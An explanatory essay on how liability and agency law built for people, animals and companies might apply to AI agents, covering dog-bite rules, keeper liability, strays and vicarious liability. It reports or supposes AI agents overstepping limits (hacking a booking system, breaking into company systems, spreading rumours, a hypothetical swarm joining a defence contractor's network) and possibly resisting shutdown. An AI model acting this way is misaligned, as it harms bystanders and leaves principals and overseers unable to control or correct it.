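# Governing AI agents with rules made for people and animals

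## What the law assumes about the people and animals it governs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step direction. Businesses already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. When an agent does harm, courts and regulators have to work with existing rules, which judges and legislators made to govern people, companies and, through their owners, animals. Some of these rules carry over to AI agents quite well, but others depend on facts about people and animals so ordinary that nobody thought to write them down, such as the fact that an employee cannot work in two shops at once.

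The law assumes that a person or animal that causes harm can be identified, linked to someone responsible, and punished or restrained. If a dog bites a postman, he can point out the dog, and a court can make the person it lives with pay or keep it muzzled. If a salesman in a phone shop lies to a customer about a warranty, the customer can describe him, the shop has him on its payroll, and he may lose his job. But if the shop uses an AI agent instead, the agent might start forty copies of itself to handle a morning rush of enquiries. All forty could make the same false promise about the warranty to several hundred customers, then shut down by noon. The shop would probably have to pay, but one could fairly say that either one agent or forty made the promise, and a regulator would find no agent still running there to suspend. The file from which all the copies ran would remain, and thousands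 of other businesses may be running copies of it too.

### Six jobs for a court or regulator

The dog, the salesman and the forty copies all leave the authorities with the same work to do:

- pick out the actor (which dog in the park, which salesman);
- find the person who answers for it;
- settle how much care that person should have taken;
- limit in advance what the actor may do, by a lead, a licence or a spending limit;
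- stop it while the harm is still going on;
- sanction it afterwards, so that it and others like it have a reason to behave better.

Contracts raise similar questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's payments agent settling a transfer with a corporate customer's treasury agent. A court would need to know for whom each agent acts, whether it had authority, whether the party it acts for had the legal capacity to make the deal, what rights and duties follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who bears the loss if something goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues want these questions answered for every act, as fast as the agents trade. Courts have never managed that for human traders, and the demand helps the case for the registration scheme the paper proposes.

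The questions themselves are ordinary, though, and they have no settled answers for AI agents. Blycha and colleagues quote the share-offering documents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in November 2026. In them, Anthropic warned investors that the law on agency, faulty products and careless professionals developed around human decisions, and that it was unclear when an AI agent's action would bind the user or business behind it.

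### What makes the jobs easy

People and animals are usually easy to identify and locate because each has one body, which is in one place at a time. A witness can point at a person, a police officer can hold him, and a fence can contain a dog because the dog can't be on both sides. The body also lasts, so the salesman who lied on Monday is the same man on Friday, and a warning on his file can still apply to him at his next shop.

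Neither people nor dogs multiply quickly. A shop that wants forty more salesmen has to find, hire and train them. Each salesman can talk to only so many customers in a day, so a manager can keep up with him, and a bad one can do only limited damage before the manager hears about it. One salesman's dishonesty is also little evidence about his colleagues, and dismissing him removes the fault.

These assumptions hold for dogs about as well as for people, although dogs of one breed share some tendencies. The law also assumes that the actor has something to lose and can know in advance that it might lose it, which is true only of people. A salesman can lose his wages, savings, reputation and liberty, and he can learn from a colleague's punishment. A dog can lose its life, but it can't read a by-law and owns nothing it could use to compensate a postman it has bitten, so legislators aim the threat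 of punishment at its keeper.

Blycha and colleagues describe the human case as a loop in which a person knows the law, acts, bears the consequence, and adjusts. For a child, the law splits the loop between child and parent, which still works because the parent can watch what the child does and correct it at roughly the child's own pace. A dog and its keeper are similar. Blycha and colleagues think the same arrangement fails for an AI agent and the business that runs it, because the responsible person cannot follow each act at machine speed and nobody has demonstrated that a penalty on that person changes what the agent does next.

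### Models, instances and swarms

The parts of an AI agent help explain why the other assumptions also fail. The main part is the model, a trained network stored as a file of numbers (its weights) that anyone who holds it can copy exactly. The organisation that trained the model is the developer. The model does nothing until someone runs it inside software that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back so that it can produce the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing and repeating.

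An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and working memory. The forty sales agents in the phone shop were instances of one model. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The shop was both, but when a travel company runs an agent that books flights for a customer, the company is the deployer and the customer is the principal.

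When an agent starts another agent, or gives an existing one part of its task, the second agent is called a sub-agent. A swarm is many instances working on a shared task, whether they run one model or several. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertised that it could direct up to 100 sub-agents. The paper also describes a hypothetical household assistant told to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, the copies consult agents built on other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. Real deployments have been less elaborate so far. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found coding tools that start worker agents in parallel,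 but no organisations deliberately connecting different agents across several business functions.

An instance is also not a machine, because successive messages in one conversation can go to different servers. Any server that holds the same model weights can continue the conversation if it receives the record so far. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a conversation that runs first in New York, then in Texas and then in California. Each chip may also be working on many conversations at once. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) notes that clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many different replies. A police officer who seized the server behind the phone shop's false promise might get pieces of many unrelated conversations, while the shop's agent kept running on another server.

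Philosophers ask, for their own reasons, what stays the same through all this. The candidates include the model, the hardware, and the model as it runs through a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Beckmann and Butlin call the last of these the virtual instance and defend it as stronger than the other two. But some services switch between models partway through a conversation, so even a virtual instance may not last for all of it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to follow the thread of conversational memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add that new tools or a new memory can change what an agent can do while the underlying model stays the same, but they leave open when it has become a different agent. A court has to choose from much the same list, though it needs a less ambitious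 answer because it only has to decide what to name in an order.

| Assumption | True of | Job that leans on it | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | People and animals | Picking out the actor, stopping it | The same weights run on many machines, and one machine serves many conversations |
| One place at a time | People and animals | Limiting what it may do | Instances act in many places at the same moment |
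| A lasting identity | People and animals | Picking out the actor, finding who answers for it | An instance may exist for minutes, and its deployer can change the model, tools or memory of a longer-lived agent |
| Slow reproduction | People and animals | Limiting what it may do | An agent can start copies of itself without anyone registering them |
| Limited output | People and animals | Setting a standard of care that a supervisor can meet | Agents act faster than a supervisor can read |
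| Faults that differ between individuals | People and, a little less, animals | Stopping and sanctioning the culprit | Instances of one model can share the same flaw |
| Something to lose | People; for animals, the keeper | Sanctioning | An agent has no property, career or liberty of its own, and scholars disagree about whether penalties can influence it |

Most of these differences arise because agents can be copied. An agent that nobody could copy would be rather like a very fast employee with no savings. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in the original can produce the same failure across a whole population of agents, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. However, instances of one model behave differently under different instructions, so a flaw may show in only some of them.

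Reid and colleagues list several practices that organisations can carry over from managing people: giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, keeping audit trails, vetting suppliers, and separating duties so that nobody both starts and approves an important action. Separating duties works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two instances of one model may share the same flaws, so this protection is much less certain when one proposes a payment and the other approves it.

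The sharpest disagreement is over whether penalties can deter an agent. Reid and colleagues write that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Arbel and colleagues disagree. They argue that because agents already change course when a route becomes slow or expensive, a penalty that sets back an agent's goal should deter it, as long as the penalty falls on whatever has the goal. Their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, is some evidence that a model can take a penalty into account when someone describes it in advance. It does not settle whether punishing one of the forty sales agents would change how the other thirty-nine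 behave.

### Persons and things

The law divides the world into persons, who hold rights and duties, and things, which hold neither. This division is older than any of these particular rules, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) trace it to Roman law in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* When a thing does harm, a court either attributes the harm to a person, such as the maker of a faulty car or the owner of an animal, or treats it as an "act of god", for which nobody is liable. A dog is legally a thing, even where statutes protect its welfare. Apparent exceptions usually turn out not to be exceptions. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the suit was against the wine, but suing goods is a way for a court to decide who should have them when their owner is absent or unknown.

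As of 2025, every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter treated AI systems as things too. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible, as Blycha and colleagues recount.

English lawyers start from the same assumption. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues reason that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on persons. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new regime.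 That is a serious objection to the view that existing law is helpless. However, the statement covers only private liability for unintended harm, not licensing, policing or criminal punishment.

Alexander and colleagues observe that the division between persons and things works best when the thing is predictable and under somebody's control. An owner should know that a dog can bite and how to prevent it, so it seems fair that the owner pays. The deployer of an AI agent may have had no good way to foresee a particular act, and some scholars use the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between where courts place responsibility and where it seems to belong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents that act in the world either comply with the law or break it, and in that practical sense are already subject to it, whatever courts call them. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless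 think that calling today's systems things causes less trouble than calling them persons would. They would reconsider only for some future systems with much more human-like abilities.

The difference between AI agents and the actors that courts already handle is one of degree, because the law stopped assuming long ago that every actor has one body. A company is a legal person, which means that it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but it has no body and can operate in a hundred towns at once. As Arbel and colleagues point out, it persists even after every shareholder, manager and employee has changed. A court can hold a company responsible when nobody knows which employee did the wrong. It can also dissolve the company, or disregard it and pursue the people behind it, neither of which is possible with a human being.

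For companies, the law mostly replaced the body with paperwork. A company has an entry on a register, named directors and an official address, and it must register any subsidiary it creates. Blycha and colleagues add a less obvious condition, which is that human beings carry out everything a company does, at human speed, and can lose their jobs or face claims. Some scholars now propose companies that AI agents would run. With registration, the phone shop's customers could find out whom to sue, but the shop's forty agents would be as fast as before and have the same flaw.

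## Treating an AI agent like an animal with a keeper

When a dog bites someone, its keeper may have to pay. The keeper is usually the owner but may be someone else in charge of the animal. Several scholars want courts to treat AI agents the same way, with the developer, the deployer or an ordinary user as the keeper. The rules are simple and require courts to find out little about the animal. For tame animals, however, liability depends on what the keeper knew, and that test is difficult to apply when ten thousand people keep copies of the same agent.

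### What a keeper has to pay for

English and American judges sorted animals into wild and tame, and made a separate rule for each.

The keeper of a wild animal is under strict liability, which means the keeper must pay for harm the animal does even after taking every reasonable care. In the leading English case, *Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co* (1890), the company's elephant injured the plaintiff. According to a legal treatise, *Section 42 Injuries By Wild Animals*, the jury found that the company did not know the elephant was dangerous. The company had to pay anyway, because elephants as a class are dangerous to people. An individual elephant's good behaviour does not excuse its keeper either. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a dog barked at a trained circus elephant, which chased the dog, injured a woman and damaged her booth. According to Casebriefs' *Behrens v.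 Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, a summary for law students, the court held that even a tame and trained elephant is legally a wild animal.

The keeper of a normally tame animal, such as a dog or a horse, is strictly liable only if the keeper knew, or had good reason to know, that this particular animal was dangerous. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) describes the danger as a trait that similar animals do not usually have. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". It is popularly known as the "one free bite" rule, which is slightly misleading because an owner can learn of the danger before any bite, for example if the dog lunges at every visitor.

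Victims can also sue the keeper of any animal for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Oxford University Press's textbook chapter on animals explains that this applies whether or not people commonly tame that kind of animal. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a zoo visitor bitten by a camel argued that the camel was wild or, if it was domestic, that the zoo had negligently kept it behind a fence so low and flimsy that it could reach people. The Court of Appeal decided that camels are domestic, and the visitor lost.

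Whether the law treats an animal as wild or tame depends as much on people as on the animal. The US Supreme Court accepted in about 1880 that tame deer could count as domestic, according to *Captive animal liability*, an article on the law of zoos. A court in Burma refused to follow *Filburn* because so many people there worked with elephants that liability without negligence would have been unjust. American courts have usually required proof of negligence in claims against government-run zoos, a report for the Alaska Legislature found. In England, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the judges' strict-liability rules with similar ones, but an animal's status under the Act depends on whether people commonly domesticate its species in the British Isles, so the camel now counts as dangerous there. Deployers of AI agents could reasonably hope for more lenient treatment once agents are as common as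 elephants were in Burma, even if the agents are no safer.

When a wild animal escapes, its keeper remains liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. But Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that an owner who does not recapture a wild animal fairly soon loses ownership of it, and the next person to catch it becomes the owner. To cover the time when nobody owns the animal, the English Act keeps the last keeper responsible until somebody else becomes the keeper.

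Civil-law countries, whose legal systems rest on legislated codes, often make keepers liable for their animals even when they are not at fault, as they do for motor vehicles. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that strict liability in general rests on someone having created a source of danger and being able to control it.

### When courts punished the animal

The law has not always held keepers mainly responsible. Roman law let the owner of an animal that had done damage choose between paying and handing the animal over to the victim. The Book of Exodus orders people to stone an ox that gores someone to death. The owner is also put to death if he had heard that the ox used to gore and had failed to keep it in, which is already a kind of scienter rule. Wilson (2024), in *Governing "Things"*, discusses this passage alongside the English deodand, an animal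 or object that had caused a death. The Crown could seize a deodand and sell it for the benefit of the poor until Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. In France in 1494, a judge heard witnesses against a pig that had killed a baby in its cradle, and sentenced the pig to hang.

Wilson attributes animal trials to an urge to retaliate. Hanging a pig that had hurt a child did at least stop it from hurting another. Deleting one instance of an AI agent achieves much less, because the model and its other copies remain. For the same reason, a deployer would lose almost nothing by handing an instance over to the victim, as Roman law let owners do with animals.

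### The case for applying the rules to machines

Roboticists proposed the comparison well before today's agents existed. In 2009 Schaerer and colleagues argued that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. In a related 2010 paper, Kelley and colleagues graded the danger of robots by the human needs they were designed to meet. Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, brought the idea to a wider public in *The New Breed* (2021), where she argues that animals are a better guide than humans to how people should treat robots and assign responsibility for them.

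Hilyard Nichols, in *The First Byte Rule* (2023), proposes using dog law in particular, arguing that it would let businesses foresee their liability and give courts a ready body of precedent. According to Pearson's *Whodunit?* (2026), Nichols's scheme treats the developer as the owner and gives it one strike, after which it is strictly liable for harm its AI does.

A great strength of these proposals is that nobody has to prove what the machine intended. The judge in *Behrens* imagined a person who wakes to find an escaped tiger on the bed and has a heart attack. The keeper would have to pay even if the tiger meant no harm. Likewise, a customer who lost money to an AI agent would not have to show that the agent meant to deceive, or even that it is capable of intent. This saves courts a good deal of trouble, but animal law is not the only way to do so. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom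 Agent*, point out that courts routinely infer or impute intent in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They argue that people build all of a robot's hardware and software, whereas an owner only trains an animal that nature supplied. They would still hold manufacturers liable, on the grounds that robots are somewhat unpredictable products. John Danaher responds in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He doubts that anyone fully understands a robot that a team has assembled from existing parts and opaque software, and notes that people have shaped domestic animals through many generations of breeding.

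Danaher also recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Farmers don't have to fit their bulls with electrodes, probably because it would be cruel. A deployer can record everything an agent does, cut its permissions and stop it in the middle of a task, and that objection doesn't apply unless agents turn out to have interests that count morally. So someone who accepts the comparison between agents and animals has a reason to ask more of an agent's keeper than of a dog's.

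A more recent version, the "Canine Agentic Framework," sorts agents into types instead of treating them all as dogs. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, developed it with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, and described it in a July 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. Its two axes are domesticity (how closely an agent is tied to a responsible person who can control it) and dangerousness (how much harm it can do). Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous.

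| Type | Domesticity | Dangerousness | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | High | Low | The Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | High | Military AI systems, which have a clear owner |
| Fox | Low | Low | An agent that spread false rumours about a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | Low | High | An agent that can empty someone's crypto wallet and has no clear owner |

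The law classes an elephant as wild because elephants are dangerous, even if a circus keeps it on a chain. Weinstock calls an agent wild when nobody controls it or answers for it, so by that definition the circus elephant would be a sort of pit bull. The four types also describe what people have done with a model, so one model could be the basis for agents of all four types. An agent that runs on an airline's website might be a Pomeranian, while another agent using the same model might be a wolf because somebody gave it a wallet and lost track of it.

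### Ten thousand first bites

The scienter rule excuses the keeper for each animal's first unexpected harm. This excuses little harm when each animal has one body and a keeper nearby, but much more when an agent has many copies. Suppose that 10,000 deployers run agents built on the same model. Each agent carries out 100 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 does harm. Together, the agents carry out a million tasks a day and cause ten harms, or about 3,650 a year.

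One deployer runs 36,500 tasks a year and can expect 0.365 harms. If the harms are independent, the chance that a deployer has at least one in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%, so roughly 3,060 of the 10,000 deployers have a first harm that year. If each deployer must learn of the danger from its own agent before it becomes strictly liable, strict liability covers none of those first harms, which are about 84% of that year's total.

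The share of harms that are first harms falls to about 58% in the second year, as more deployers have had their warning, assuming they all keep the same model. If they switch to a new model every year, and a court treats each one as a new animal, the share returns to 84% each year. The rule also favours small deployers. Among businesses that run 1,000 tasks a day instead of 100, only about 27% of the first year's harms would be first harms. A large business might therefore be tempted to spread its agents over many subsidiaries.

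The result is very different if one harm anywhere puts every deployer of the model on notice. If deployers learn of it immediately, only one harm escapes the rule. If the news takes two weeks to reach them, about 140 harms escape, which is still less than 4%.

| What counts as the animal | Harms that escape strict liability in the first year | Share of 3,650 |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance, with a new one for every task | About 3,650 | About 100% |
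| Each deployer's agent | About 3,060 | About 84% |
| The model, with instant notice to all deployers | 1 | About 0.03% |
| A species that the law already classes as dangerous | 0 | 0% |

Lior thinks choosing between the wild and tame rules adds nothing of value, because both would most likely lead to strict liability for AI. That may be true of one household robot with a long history, but across 10,000 deployers the choice decides whether about five-sixths of the victims can claim under strict liability. Without it, they could still sue for negligence, and some could rely on a contract. But a deployer who bought a reputable model, gave it sensible permissions and had never seen it do harm would have a good defence to a negligence claim.

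Assuming that instances fail independently makes the model-wide rule look better than it is. Instances of one model can fail together, for example when they all read the same misleading web page on the same morning. Thousands of harms could then occur before anyone had knowledge to share, and only a rule that doesn't require knowledge would cover them.

### Animal, breed or species

A court applying these rules would have to decide what counts as the animal. Each instance is the least useful choice, because an instance that lasts for one task never acquires a history. Treating the whole model as one animal solves that problem, but the animal then has 10,000 keepers. Liability under the scienter rule depends on what the particular keeper knew, and a florist in Leeds who uses the model does not know what it did to a bank's customer in Ohio unless someone tells her.

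A breed is a closer comparison for an AI model. Dogs of one breed share tendencies but differ in upbringing, much as instances of a model share weights but differ in their instructions. Instances vary much less than dogs, so harm by one instance is stronger evidence about the others than one spaniel's bite is about other spaniels. Some laws already apply by breed, such as Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which restricts pit bull terriers regardless of what the individual dog has done.

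Treating an agent as a dangerous species would be the strictest choice, since the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable from the first harm. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. A "dangerous species" of agent might be one with known criminal tendencies, one that lacks safeguards, or one built on an open model that nobody has tested properly. Krook concedes that a user would escape liability if the agent had never behaved dangerously before, and that sporadic misbehaviour would be hard to know about. However, this concession assumes that the keeper of a dangerous species must know of the danger to be liable, whereas the Act requires knowledge only for species that are not classed as dangerous. If Parliament listed a model as dangerous, the user would be liable even without knowing of the danger.

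The difficulty is deciding what to list. Pearson thinks it is a leap to treat users of mainstream AI as if they had let a bear loose in the neighbourhood, because the risks are much less obvious and many developers do invest in safety. Lior thinks it would be arbitrary to sort these systems into wild and tame, because people have trained all of them and nobody can see how they reach decisions. In the invented example, people might also disagree because they see different numbers of harms. An average deployer sees one every two years and nine months and would probably call the agent tame, while a regulator who looks at all the deployers together sees ten a day.

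Counting harms across deployers would make the sorting less arbitrary than Lior expects, since a regulator could compare models by how often and how badly they go wrong. The regulator would have to classify each model together with the permissions its deployers give it, because the same model is much less dangerous answering questions about warranties than moving money, as Weinstock's remark about access to money implies. Somebody would also need to keep the list up to date, because developers replace their models every few months. The judges in *McQuaker*, by contrast, could settle the legal status of every camel in one case, at least until Parliament intervened.

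### The developer as breeder

If the model is a breed, its developer is the breeder. A breeder who sells a dog he knows is savage without warning the buyer can be liable for negligence, but he is not normally liable for every bite that later owners fail to prevent. By analogy, a developer would have to test a model before release and tell deployers about the dangers it found. The first-harm calculation implies a further duty, more important for models than for dogs, to collect reports of harm from all deployers and pass them on quickly. Without these reports, a harm seen by one deployer could not in practice give the others knowledge of the model's dangers.

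A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct the fault in every copy at once, whereas a breeder cannot retrain puppies that have gone to new homes. A developer that has published the model's weights has lost most of this power and can do little more than issue a warning.

Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the standard for judging how developers build and release general-purpose models, partly because it is so flexible. But negligence makes developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and a developer might test a model thoroughly and still miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks. If the deployers had no warning either, most of the victims in the example could not recover damages from anyone.

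Nichols avoids this by making the developer the owner, with one strike for the whole model. Pearson objects that a developer does not control its AI as a pet owner controls a dog, because no harm would occur if users didn't run it. Pearson adds, citing Nichols, that AI harms are harder to sort into categories than dog bites, so a first harm may not help much in predicting the next. That weakens the scheme less than it seems to, because even if a developer got a separate free strike for each of fifty kinds of harm, those strikes would cover only 50 of the 3,650 harms.

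Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" that would make ordinary users liable only if they had been reckless. The shield would not cover users who are experts, who chose an obviously dangerous model, or whose own use of the same model had already led to similar harm. The last exception is a modified first-bite rule, and because it considers each user's history separately, users would escape liability for most first harms. But Pearson moves that liability to the company that developed or marketed the model, so victims would still have someone to sue. This move is persuasive because users have had thousands of years to learn how dogs behave but only about three or four to learn how chatbots do, and the company is far better placed to notice a pattern in thousands of separate accidents.

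Businesses that deploy agents deserve less protection than Pearson's users because they decide what an agent may access, much as a dog's keeper decides whether to let it off the lead in the park. It makes sense for the developer to answer for faults that all the copies share, and for the deployer to answer for where it let its own copies operate.

### Strays and collars

All of this assumes that the agent has a keeper and that the victim can find them. Weinstock describes two ways this may fail. Someone may start an agent and forget about it, leaving what Weinstock calls the equivalent of a stray dog. Or there may be so many layers of agents reporting to one another that nobody can trace an act to a principal.

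Fagan deals with the first kind of case through property law. An agent that loses its link to its creator resembles a lost pet without a tag. Ownership is easier to settle when one agent starts another, because the owner of a mother animal generally owns her young, and the owner of the first agent could likewise own the second. If nobody can trace an agent to an owner, Fagan would decide ownership by where the agent runs. If it runs on a company's private servers, the company should own it, much as landowners tend to own the beavers and honeybees that live on their land. If it is loose on a public cloud service, Fagan would treat it like a roaming animal and award it to the first person who gains control of it.

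This gives people a reason to catch a profitable stray, but not one that has just taken a stranger's money, since the new owner might inherit the resulting claims. Fagan therefore suggests that governments or charities pay bounties for agents that cost more to catch than they are worth. Owners also must not be able to avoid paying by losing ownership. Fagan warns that some creators will make their agents untraceable to escape tax and liability. The English rule that the last keeper remains responsible would remove the incentive, but a court can apply it only if it can identify the last keeper.

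An AI agent can do harm far from its keeper, even when the keeper is known. A dog bites people near its home, where neighbours know who owns it and the owner can mend the fence, but an agent in Leeds can defraud someone in Brazil, where different rules on keepers apply. It is also harder to tell whether an agent has escaped. An elephant in the high street has clearly escaped, but an agent that contacts strangers on another continent may be doing the job its deployer gave it. A court would have to ask whether the agent had exceeded its permissions, which may be vague or known only to the deployer.

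Weinstock proposes a digital equivalent of a dog collar, which would identify an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without this identification, while a shop's website could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock and colleagues have been studying the Charter of the Forest (1217) as a precedent for such graded rules. The Charter required people living in England's royal forests to have three claws cut from each of their dogs' forefeet, to stop the dogs from chasing the king's deer. A shop that blocks purchases by agents similarly restricts them in advance, regardless of who owns them.

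Weinstock hopes that such rules would also draw in agents that nobody controls. Wolves are said to have domesticated themselves by behaving well at the edge of the village, where people fed them. An agent that needs to use banks and shops might accept a collar for similar reasons, although a person or organisation would still have to agree to be named as its keeper. Weinstock would also consider something like incorporation, so that agents could appear in court themselves.

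Collars that identify an agent's owner would deal fairly well with strays and distant keepers if most websites worth visiting required them. They would help with an agent's first harm only if they also identified the model. With only the owner's name, a victim would know whom to sue, but the owner could reply that his agent had never done anything like it before. If the collar also named the model, the victim could look up what other copies of it had done.

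## Holding the user or developer liable, as for an employee

Animal law deals with harm, but AI agents also make promises. Rules about animals therefore can't settle whether a shop must honour a warranty that its AI agent made up. For human staff, courts settle such questions with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They also use vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work. Judges developed both for human agents, who can accept a job, owe duties and commit wrongs, so they may suit AI agents less well than they appear to.

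### What a human agent owes the principal

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. It describes agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control.

An agent may do only what the principal has authorised. Instructions are never complete, so the agent has to interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask the principal. Customers can't see the instructions, which is why courts also recognise apparent authority. If a shop's own conduct gives a customer good reason to believe that a salesman can offer a warranty, the shop has to honour any warranty he offers, even if the manager had privately told him not to offer one. This rule doesn't depend on what the salesman was thinking, so courts can apply it fairly easily to a chatbot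 on the shop's website.

The agent also owes the principal loyalty. According to Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (Notre Dame Law Review, 2026), this means an agent may not take a private profit from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's secrets for anyone else's purposes. The agent must also be honest and pass on facts the principal would want to know.

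Human agents can't normally hand their work to somebody else. The Restatement allows it if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency, when the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. An agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

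Economists study the same relationships but focus more on information than on duties. Before a shop hires a salesman, he knows better than the shop whether he is any good. Once hired, he also knows better whether he worked hard or just had a lucky month. His aims also differ from the shop's, since he may care more about this month's commission than about whether customers come back next year. "Agency costs" are the resulting losses plus whatever the shop spends on contracts and supervision to reduce them. The shop can't eliminate these costs, because checking every sale would take a manager about as much work as doing the selling.

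### The problems that carry over

Kolt argues that AI agents bring back most of the old problems of delegation, but that few of the remedies still work. One of his examples is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't said which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it, so the agent has to use its discretion.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The user had authorised the agent to get him a place, but presumably not by hacking, and most human assistants would have understood that they shouldn't commit a crime for a fitness class. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that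 they ask more often, but each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

Hidden information is also a problem, because a business often can't tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job. If the job is hard to measure, the business may not be able to tell afterwards either. A human agent must disclose what he knows or should know. It is unclear how a court would apply that duty to an AI agent, because researchers are still working out how to establish what a model "knows" and whether it reports this accurately.

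As for loyalty, Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate worry is that the company that built the agent might use a customer's confidential information to write personalised advertisements or train new models. There could also be a conflict of interest if a buyer and a seller negotiate a price through agents from the same company. A human agent who worked for both sides would normally need their consent. Kolt considers a presumption of disloyalty, which the AI agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user.

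A court might also have to decide whether an AI agent may hire a person to do something it can't do itself, or whether a sub-agent should report to the agent that started it or to the human principal. The emergency exception also fits AI agents poorly. An AI agent can nearly always message its principal within a second, but the principal may be asleep, and the agent could take several thousand more steps before the principal replies.

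### Pay, supervision and dismissal

Employers have several ways to keep human agents in line, and Kolt doubts that any of them will work well on AI agents.

Commissions and bonuses work because salespeople want money. An AI agent pursues the goals set by its training and instructions, and training it to want money for itself would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that incentives often target the wrong problem. They address bad motives, such as those of a dishonest chief executive, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates the refund policy may simply be unable to do the job.

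That second point was more convincing when AI agents were clumsy. The models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were very capable, and their failure was more like the salesman's. They pursued a goal in a way their principal didn't want, though not out of greed.

AI agents are harder to supervise than employees because they work fast, in great numbers, and sometimes in ways nobody expects. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on how odd it is to ask humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might fail too, and people might trust the arrangement too much. But an AI agent can keep a complete record of its actions, which no employee does. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning it writes down, though this may not reflect how it reached its decision.

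If a human agent misbehaves, the principal can dismiss him, a court can fine him, and his reputation may suffer. But a business that depends on an AI agent may find it expensive to switch off, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist shutdown. Fines and a damaged reputation won't deter an agent that doesn't value money or reputation. Training an agent to value its freedom might make it respond to threats, but would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

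All of this concerns pressure on the agent itself, but the companies that build and deploy AI agents still care about money and reputation. Kolt would base their liability on how well they could have prevented the harm and whether they have the resources to repair it. He also wants agents to be more visible, through identifiers, activity logs and better access for outside auditors, and to take account of people other than their users. He draws on agency law for these proposals but does not claim that it already applies directly to AI agents.

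### A wrong that nobody committed

The most obvious way to make a company pay for harm caused by its AI agent would be to treat the agent as an employee. If a delivery firm's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver has committed a tort, which is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Under vicarious liability, the firm is liable too, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully.

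Now suppose an AI agent drives the van and makes the same mistake. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe explains that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent can't commit one, because the law imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and a co-author write that telling AI agents to follow the law is, at present, a bit like telling cows to. If the firm has been careful, the cyclist may have nobody to sue under the rule for employees, even though vicarious liability exists for just this kind of case.

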